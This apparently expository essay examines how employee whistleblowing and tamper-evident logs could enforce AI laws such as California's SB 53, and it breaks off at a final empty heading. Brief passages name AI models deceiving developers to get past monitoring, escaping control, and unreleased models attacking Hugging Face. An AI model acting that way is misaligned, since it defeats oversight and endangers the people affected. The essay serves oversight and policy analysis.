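# Internal whistleblowing and record-keeping as enforcement of rules inside AI firms

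## How staff reports and records enforce a company's rules

Companies that develop advanced AI work under rules set by governments and by the companies themselves. A rule may limit how much computation goes into training a model, or require the company to report certain accidents. Whoever enforces a rule needs evidence of whether the company has broken it. Much of that evidence is inside the company, in its records and in what employees know about whether those records are true. An employee who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside the company or outside, is a whistleblower. Both kinds of evidence are vulnerable because the managers they might expose control the records and employ the witnesses.

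A company might tell a regulator that none of its training runs used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on a chip, and the total is the usual measure of compute, the processing that goes into a model. The same figure determines which developers are covered by California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026. If the regulator asked for proof, the company could send its job log, a list of what ran on its chips, when and for how long. But the company's own software would have written the log, its engineers could edit it, and its lawyers would have chosen which part to send.

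Now suppose the declaration is false. The company trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but split the training into two jobs of 0.75 × 10^26 each and started the second from the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) saved by the first. Every number in the log is correct, but it lists the jobs as two unrelated runs, both under the limit.

### How a record fails

A record can fail because nobody made it, because somebody altered it, or because nobody showed it to the person who needed it. In the split run, the record linking the two jobs was missing because an engineer left a field blank. She could also have started the second job outside the scheduling software that writes the log. A manager can prevent a record by asking the team to discuss an incident by phone and write nothing down, and the company's leaders can prevent many by deciding that a whole class of work needs no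 log.

Altering a record takes access or authority. An engineer with administrator rights can edit an entry. A manager, even without those rights, can have a training run reclassified as testing, or a serious incident as minor. Leadership can shorten how long the company keeps its logs, which deletes old entries without anyone having to select them. Cryptographic methods can reveal later changes to an entry, but they don't help if the entry was false when written.

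Companies can also withhold records that are true and complete. An engineer might omit one cluster of chips when exporting a log for an auditor, a manager might withhold an incident report, or the leadership and its lawyers might call a document a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists trade secrecy and copyright among the possible obstacles to disclosure about AI, and suggests whistleblowing as one way to overcome them.

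Rule-breaking by a company's leaders can be harder to detect than rule-breaking by an engineer, because the leaders decide what the recording system is, while an engineer has to get around it. A failure that starts with the leaders can therefore look like ordinary policy and leave very little evidence.

### Why records and reports need each other

If the engineer reports that the two jobs were really one, and no log exists, the regulator has only her word against the company's. With a log, the regulator knows to ask for the file that the second job loaded when it started, its time stamp, and the name of the job that wrote it. The regulator can also use these records to clear the company if she is mistaken.

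Staff reports also help keep records accurate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. They observe that a violator could forge the documents a financial auditor reads, but that forgery becomes harder where employees may report it. The same reasoning applies to companies. A forged entry has to agree with other documents and with what everyone who did the work remembers, and any of those people may report the forgery.

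An employee can expose a false record without knowing that anybody broke a rule. An engineer who loaded saved weights may never have heard of the rule, but if she is shown the log, she will see that it misdescribes her own job. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors let employees privately check the parts of a declaration that concern their work. Their list of people who would know about undeclared use of a known computing cluster includes the researchers who did the work, the officials who ordered it, the staff who run the cluster and anyone who tampered with the monitoring. For a hidden data centre, the list also includes builders, suppliers of chips and energy, and the finance and legal departments.

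Without staff reports and records, an enforcer depends on what the company chooses to tell it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most of what is known about AI developers' practices comes from what those developers deliberately disclose, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. They advise the state to "trust but verify", and they count whistleblower protection among the means of verifying.

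### When breaking a rule pays

A company that weighs a violation coldly compares what it would gain with what it can expect to lose. Let G be the gain, F the penalty, and q the probability that the violation comes to light and the penalty follows. Breaking the rule pays only if

G > q × F.

If the oversized run is worth $50 million to the company and the penalty is $200 million, the run pays as long as q stays below 25%. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, apply the same reasoning to treaties: a state has less reason to break an AI agreement when others are more likely to find out. The condition has to hold for whoever makes the decision. A manager who earns a promotion from the run while the shareholders pay the fine has a different G and F, and probably a stronger incentive to go ahead.

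Employees enter the sum through q. Suppose that n people know of the violation and that each, independently of the others, has a probability p of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, this comes to about 23% for 5 people and 64% for 20. In the example, the company can still expect to profit from the run if five people know the secret. A sixth person raises the probability to 26%, and the company can no longer expect to profit.

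In that calculation, every report leads to a penalty. If only half do, because investigators have no records to check the others against, a company can still expect to gain from a violation that thirteen people know about. Good records deter violations by making a report more likely to end in a penalty, so a company that intends to cheat has a reason to keep poor ones even if nobody ever asks to see them.

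The 5% figure is a convenient assumption that nobody has measured. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression, as a yearly rate of exposure, to estimate how long large groups can keep a secret. He worked backwards from three exposed secrets: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His values for p run from about 0.0004% to 0.025% per person per year. He meant them as lower bounds, and reached them by counting whole workforces as if everyone had known. For the FBI he used 500 people, although only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at issue. Using 28 instead raises p to roughly 0.4% a year, still less than a tenth of 5%. He also concedes that exposed secrets may not be typical of all secrets, which would make his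 estimates too high.

There is reason to expect a higher p at an AI company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that people who work on a clandestine training run may fear what they are building. Employees who hide a fraud seldom have a comparable fear for their own lives. Still, on the historical evidence, 5% seems high for a workforce that nobody has encouraged or protected. Protection from punishment and, where a law provides it, a share of the fine are meant to raise p.

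The other number, n, includes only people who know enough to recognise the violation, and a careful violator keeps that group small. A model's full list of contributors can therefore overstate n. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. With p at 5%, exposure would be almost certain if everyone in even the smallest of these groups knew of the violation. Grimes suspects that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. AI may reduce n further, since a company that hands its engineering to AI systems needs fewer people who could testify. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility as a weakness of their own proposal.

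### Why twenty witnesses are not twenty chances

The formula holds only if employees decide independently, and colleagues do not, partly because they share loyalties. They chose the same employer, often for the same reasons, and many own its stock. Grimes expects p to vary with how invested people are in the secret, and Baker and colleagues doubt whether any incentive would overcome a determined effort to pick loyal staff and keep each of them ignorant of the rest.

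Staff also share fears. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI stated that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons the company first gave them were probably pretexts. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but the answer hardly affects the arithmetic. Everyone at the company heard about the same dismissals at about the same time, so their judgements about the risk of speaking up were not independent.

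If 20 people know of a violation and each independently reports it with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one report is 64%. Suppose instead that half of all companies frighten their staff so much that nobody reports, while in the other half each person who knows reports with a probability of 10%. The average probability is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report from 20 people falls to 44%, and more witnesses cannot raise it above 50%.

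Witnesses who know that colleagues are also aware of a violation may each wait for someone else to report it. Reporting puts a heavy burden on the person who does it but benefits everybody, so every witness would rather a colleague did it, and the more colleagues know, the easier it is to believe that one of them will. If this lowers each witness's chance of reporting from 5% to 1% as the group grows from 5 to 20, the chance that at least one of them reports falls from 23% to 18%, so the violator is safer with the larger group.

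### Rules for staff and rules for management

How well staff reports and records enforce a rule depends largely on who broke it. If an engineer uses chips booked for an approved project to train something else, or keeps an embarrassing incident out of the log, the leadership wants to know. To find out, it needs only a log that the engineer cannot edit and colleagues willing to make an internal report, which is a report to a manager, a compliance office or the board. The person reporting, the recipient and the employer all want the rule enforced, and the company can enforce it with its ordinary disciplinary powers.

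Suppose instead that the company's leaders ordered the split run themselves because a rival was about to overtake them. An internal report would then go to someone who already knows. That person controls the log and any investigation, and can also retaliate against the reporter by dismissing her, demoting her, taking away her shares or harming her in some other way. Rules that bind management therefore need a recipient whom management does not control. The employee could report to a part of the board that does not answer to the chief executive, or make an external report to a regulator, a legislator, a court or the press. In an intermediate case, a middle manager deceives both the leadership and the regulator. An employee can safely report him to his superiors, provided that the report does not pass through him.

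Companies do not always separate the people who receive complaints from those who would defend the company against them. In late 2025 Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which would have to do both. A board may not be independent enough to help either. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter who say staff had been taking security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before the end of 2022. Some came away convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Poor security is not in itself a broken rule, but the episode shows that employees can take concerns to the top of a company and still believe that nobody there will act.

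Whistleblowers tend to report outside their organisation. Half of the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report externally, and over 80% made their last one externally. The cases come from lists of famous and successful whistleblowers, so they probably exaggerate how often people persist. Beri and Baker also cite research on less selective samples that found the same shift towards external reporting. However, external reporting is of limited use if the company has broken only a promise. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have violated no law, and whistleblower statutes often protect only reports of legal violations.

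At AI developers, the second kind of enforcement, against management, matters most before a model's release, because customers and independent researchers can't test a product until it is on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and struggle to control them in internal tests. Unreleased models also carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which would apply to work that no outsider sees. Some insiders discuss keeping future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Outsiders would then never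 have a product to test, and would depend on training logs and on the people who know whether those logs are accurate.

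## What frontier AI developers must already record and report

California's SB 53 would apply to the company that split its training run in two, whatever its job log showed. The act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, shows that the count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to the model. The two jobs of 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP therefore count as 1.5 × 10^26 for one model, which is above the threshold. But the act doesn't require the company to keep a log that would show how the jobs were connected, or to report their total to the state.

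SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act use training compute to decide which companies have to publish and report, but none of them caps compute. Each company has to classify itself, and outsiders can seldom check the result. In January 2026 the legal think tank LawAI listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

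### The duties in California and New York

Most duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a basic description of each model they release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in March 2026 to follow California's act closely, and its final text differs mainly in its deadlines and penalties.

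| | SB 53 (California), since 1 January 2026 | RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Published online and reviewed yearly; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The same, but the framework must go into detail |
| Transparency report on each new model | Published by the time of release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
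| Risk from internal use (large developers) | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Critical safety incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | Report to the New York office within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief that it happened |
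| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police | The same |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Statement of names, addresses, owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Retention | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | The same |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

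A frontier AI framework is the company's own account of how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. Both acts require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that a company that broke its own safety policy might not have violated any law. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that does so. If a company wrote a promise to log compute into its framework, that promise would also become binding, although the company could later drop it by publishing the change and its reasons.

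Both acts ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. To show that a statement was unreasonable, the state would need to know what staff had already found. That evidence is in test results and internal messages, which neither act requires the company to keep. The five-year retention duty covers only what a company has cut from a published document, for example to protect a trade secret. A company could therefore publish an accurate summary of its tests and delete the underlying results.

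The deadlines for reporting incidents start at different moments in California and New York. Suppose an alert reaches an engineer on a Monday with enough detail to show that a critical incident has happened, and a committee classifies it as critical a week later. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee met, and that its 15 days began then. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so the deadline would probably have passed on Thursday, four days before the committee met. Anyone checking whether the report was late needs a record of who knew what and when.

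The penalties are small compared with what a large developer might gain by breaking the rules. If hiding an incident is worth $50 million to the company and California treats it as one violation, the fine is at most $1 million, so breaking the rules is profitable (G > q × F) even if exposure is certain. Publicity or the prospect of a stricter law may worry the company more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the civil penalties in both acts apply only to large ones.

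Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report incidents. The law's framework duty and a requirement for yearly outside audits take effect in January 2028.

### Which events count as incidents

The incident definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

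- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm done in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

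A critical safety incident, under both acts, is any of these four events:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the company's control), that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. Death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over a frontier model.
4. Deception by a frontier model against its developer, used to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it, and if the way it happens shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

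The first three headings require harm to have occurred. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company need not report the theft as a critical safety incident in either state. The same applies if a model escapes its developer's control and engineers stop it before it injures anyone, unless it also deceived the developer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably qualify only under the fourth heading if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. The company is the first to judge whether the deception materially increased the risk.

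According to the legal publisher Mondaq, New York's act before its amendment also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorised access to its weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The narrower definition spares the state many false alarms, but it also deprives the state of reports about near misses, which it could use to prevent the first serious injury.

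LawAI points out that SB 53 does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and a company may know of such a danger without having an incident to report. Some of that information should reach the state through the summaries on internal use, or the public through a transparency report, but the company writes both.

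Staff cannot look up whether their employer has reported an incident, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. An employee who witnessed an incident may therefore wrongly suspect that the company concealed it. LawAI expects this risk to encourage companies to tell staff when they have filed a report, since an employee who believes the company missed its deadline can go to the attorney general.

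### The European rules

The EU's AI Act starts at a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and its incident deadlines cover more kinds of event. A comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, updated in July 2026, sets out the duties in the act's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the act. The regulator, the European AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can also exempt a model above the threshold or apply the rules to one below it.

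Companies that signed the code have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the exfiltration of model weights. They have ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until an incident is resolved, they send an update at least every four weeks, and they file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events and the corrective measures. Companies keep this documentation for at least five years.

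The theft that a company would not have to report in California or New York must therefore be reported in Europe within five days. A company that serves both the American and European markets already needs a way to detect, investigate and document such a theft, so extending the American definitions to cover it would add little to its work.

The code also requires a company to report to the AI Office before putting a model on the European market. The report must describe the model's architecture and capabilities, explain how the company assessed the risks, and justify its view that they are acceptable. California and New York require less information, in a transparency report due by the time of release. Under both acts, release means making the model available to a third party, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need a transparency report.

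### The missing compute ledger

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to keep a compute ledger, a record of which chips ran which job, for whom, for how long and for what stated purpose. METR's comparison, which only summarizes the laws, mentions no such duty in Illinois or the EU. Companies keep job logs anyway to schedule work and divide up costs, but neither state act stops them from deleting the logs.

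This gap matters more for the split training run than any of the reporting deadlines do. An engineer might tell California's attorney general that the two jobs trained one model and that her company is a frontier developer that has published nothing. If she is right about the jobs, the company would meet the definition, but the logs that could prove it might no longer exist, and SB 53 would not have required the company to keep them.

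New York's registration statement must include details such as owners and telephone contacts, but the act does not require a figure for compute. However, the New York office may consider further reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. It could try to use that power to ask for a compute declaration without a new statute.

### Whether a federal law would replace the state duties

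A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, an effect called pre-emption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, so the state duties remained in force.

Several attempts to override state AI laws had already failed or stalled. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, the president ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have added federal duties and restricted state rules for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft included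 protections for whistleblowers.

The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsor's guide to the bill, *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws this clause targeted. The guide lists no section on whistleblowers.

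The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter on incidents than the laws it would displace. It treats unauthorised access to weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, and developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so if hiding an incident gained a company $50 million, the fine could match that gain after 50 days. But the bill's ban on false statements is weaker than California's, because it covers only statements in a model's transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate.

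Supporters of pre-emption want companies to have one set of rules. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. At a December debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent requirements cost smaller businesses most. His association estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and nearly all of the sum is extra tax revenue from an assumed faster adoption of AI.

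The argument that state AI laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and cover the same risks, and their main duties don't apply to small businesses. A company could meet all three incident deadlines by meeting the shortest one. California and New York can also approve a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own and let companies follow it instead.

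Opponents fear that a weak or slow federal law would have no state rules to back it up. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze, which they expected technology companies to use in court against state measures. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and one of the signatories, said at the December debate that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

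The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in Capitol Releases, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives developers at least a year to publish a framework and the government 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If the state duties lapsed on the day the bill became law, companies might have nobody to report incidents to for some months.

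The bill began to change after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, though she had not yet published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the new version kept the 72-hour deadline, that deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one.

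### Turning a vague duty into a checkable one

A regulator can check a duty more easily if the rule specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, when it is due and which facts the record must contain. The regulator also needs a way to find out whether anything is missing. SB 53's duty on internal use lacks most of these. A large developer must send the state "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models. A company that made no assessment could claim it had nothing to send, although its framework should commit it to making one.

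The duty could be rewritten like this:

| | SB 53 | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The large frontier developer | A named executive, with a named deputy |
| Trigger | An assessment of risk from internal use | The end of each quarter, whether or not anyone made an assessment |
| Deadline | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | 15 days after the quarter ends |
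| Required fields | A summary | Each frontier model in internal use, when that use began, who had access, the date and result of its latest assessment, and the reason if it had none |
| Test of completeness | None | Every frontier model that answered a request during the quarter, according to the access logs, is on the list |

If the access logs show staff using five frontier models but the summary lists four, the regulator can ask about the fifth without first judging how dangerous it is. An employee who used that model can also spot the omission, even if she has never worked on safety. The rule would need to specify which versions of a model count separately, because a company may save hundreds during training.

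The rewritten duty still doesn't ensure a good assessment, since a company could do a careless one and fill in every field. The completeness test also works only if different people keep the summary and the access logs. A manager who can edit both can remove the fifth model from each.

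## Making records hard to falsify

Cryptography can expose a manager who edits both the access logs and the summary, if somebody outside the company holds a small piece of data about the logs. The law can punish people who make or sign false entries, but a prosecutor has to prove what the record contained, who changed it and when, which is much easier if nobody can secretly rewrite the log.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

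A hash function is a calculation that turns any piece of data, from one word to a whole archive, into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has kept a file's hash can check later whether a copy is identical to the original.

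A hash chain extends this to a log that keeps growing. Each day the software takes the new entry, joins it to the previous day's fingerprint and hashes the two together:

h(t) = H(h(t − 1) ‖ e(t)).

Here e(t) is the entry for day t, h(t) is that day's fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose the software at the company that split its training run did record how the two jobs were connected. Weeks later, a manager edits the entry for day 12 to make it look as if the second job started from scratch. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

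| Day | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Job 1 ends and saves its weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 12 | Job 2 starts from job 1's weights | a930 | 52fd |
| 13 | Job 2 runs on 8,000 chips | 0be4 | c817 |
| 14 | Job 2 runs on 8,000 chips | f26a | 39d0 |

The manager did not edit the entries for days 13 and 14, but their fingerprints change too, because each day's fingerprint is calculated partly from the previous day's. If she does not update the stored fingerprints, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at day 12.

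### Why an outsider has to hold the fingerprint

A careful manager with administrator rights would recalculate every fingerprint from day 12 onwards, which takes a computer very little time. The rewritten log would then be consistent, and an inspector who received only that log would have nothing to compare it with.

Suppose, however, that the company sent the fingerprint f26a to the regulator on day 14. An inspector who recalculates the chain now gets 39d0, and knows that somebody changed an entry on or before that day. If the regulator received a fingerprint every day, the inspector can also see that the earliest change was on day 12. The inspector needs a backup or a witness to find out what the original entry contained, because the fingerprint won't reveal it.

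A fingerprint deposited with an outsider in this way is an external commitment. It takes up almost no space and discloses nothing about the company's work if the software adds a random value to each entry before hashing it. Without the random value, an outsider could guess the likely entries, hash each guess and look for a match. The company also has to deposit fingerprints often, because a manager can freely rewrite anything logged since the last one. With weekly deposits, she has up to a week to change an entry.

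*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log for cases where nobody trusts the organisation that runs it. Whoever submits an entry receives a signed commitment and immediately passes it to outside auditors. After that, the organisation can't rewrite the entry unnoticed, even with the submitter's help. The design still needs at least one honest auditor, and somebody has to carry out the checks, because false records can go unnoticed for years if nobody examines the log.

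A dishonest company might also keep two versions of its log and give different auditors fingerprints from different versions. Each version would pass every test when checked alone. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare their fingerprints, or that the organisation publish them where everyone receives the same ones.

The same weakness affects Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The logs let site owners spot certificates issued without their knowledge. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the system's second version, warns that a misbehaving log could show inconsistent versions to different users. It leaves the remedy to other work and advises treating each log as a trusted third party. A regulator that suspects an AI company of cheating can't treat the company's log that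 way, so it should insist on publication or on several recipients who compare what they receive.

### Proving one entry among a million

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is laborious, because the auditor has to work through everything logged between that entry and the latest fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needed about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

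The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which combines entries in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then hashes the results two at a time, which gives four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. The company deposits the root with an outsider.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company hands over the entry and three hashes:

1. the hash of entry 4, which the auditor combines with the hash of entry 3;
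2. the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, which the auditor combines with the result;
3. the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, which completes the root.

If the auditor's result matches the root lodged earlier, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form. A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 = 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The company can prove what it recorded about one training job without disclosing the other 999,999 entries.

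A similar proof shows that the company has only added to the log since an earlier date. In Laurie and colleagues' specification, this proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries. The log also takes little computing power. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

None of these methods detects a false or missing entry. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could "insert garbage", and their log would preserve it like any other entry. In the original split run, an engineer left the field that linked the two jobs blank, and a hash chain would have preserved the blank. A fingerprint cannot restore a log that the company destroys, although the outsider who holds the fingerprint will know that the log existed. The methods do force a company that lies to settle on its false version at once, before it knows which questions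 an investigator will ask or which documents an employee has kept.

### Separating those who run jobs from those who keep the logs

A company can reduce false and missing entries by having its scheduling software write them instead of relying on people. The software can record each job when it starts, along with the name of any weights file the job loads, so engineers have no field to leave blank. This works only if engineers have no other way to start a job.

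The people who run jobs should also be unable to change the logs, and the people who administer the logs should be unable to run jobs. Falsifying an entry then takes two people, each of whom could testify against the other. The two teams need different managers too. If both report to the head of infrastructure, she can have an entry falsified with one instruction. If the log administrators report to an internal auditor who reports to a committee of the board, she would need help from someone outside her department. A chief executive who can dismiss the auditor can still get around this separation.

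Financial regulators have gone further and put the log outside the firms. US exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, so a broker that edits its own records can't edit the copy there. The exchanges run the database jointly with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* describes a November 2026 proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to take direct control of the database. Firms would still have to synchronise their clocks, time-stamp and correct their reports, and keep their own records for at least three years.

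The SEC's chairman put the audit trail's operating costs at nearly $250 million a year before recent changes cut them by more than $100 million. A database of large training jobs at a handful of AI companies should cost much less because it would have far fewer entries. But the companies would probably resist handing over details of their research, which an external commitment doesn't require.

Companies can also use write-once storage, which lets software add data but not change or erase it before a set date. This protects a log's contents as well as revealing edits, but Crosby and Wallach point out that its security depends on the equipment working correctly. An insider with physical access might replace the disks. An external commitment would expose the replacement, and a second copy held by another team could restore the lost data.

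### How long to keep records, and when to delete them

Companies should keep records for at least as long as the regulator has to bring a case. Most SEC enforcement actions have a time limit of five years or longer, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*. If an AI company faced a five-year limit but deleted its job logs after two years, the regulator could still bring a case during the remaining three years but might be unable to prove it.

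A US company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has a separate duty to stop routinely deleting relevant records. Its lawyers usually tell staff to keep them through an instruction called a legal hold. If the company deliberately lets electronic evidence disappear, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence in an antitrust suit by Epic Games, because it let employees decide whether to keep chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. A legal hold can't recover records the company deleted before anyone suspected a violation, so it can't replace a fixed retention period.

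Keeping every record conflicts with privacy. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The court ended this general duty to keep conversations that autumn. European data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and people can often demand that a company erase theirs. The law makes an exception for data that European or national law requires the company to keep, such as logs with a statutory retention period. A company that keeps logs by choice needs another justification.

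The technical design can reduce the conflict. A company can store names and conversations in separate files and put only their fingerprints in the log. Deleting a file then leaves the chain of fingerprints intact. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries and prove that the deletion followed the rules. Each branch of the tree could record the latest date to which any of its entries must be kept. After that date, the company deletes the entries but keeps the branch's fingerprint and date, so an auditor can confirm that no entry in the branch had to be kept longer. The auditor could not tell from these whether an entry had been given a falsely early date.

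### Making executives sign for the record

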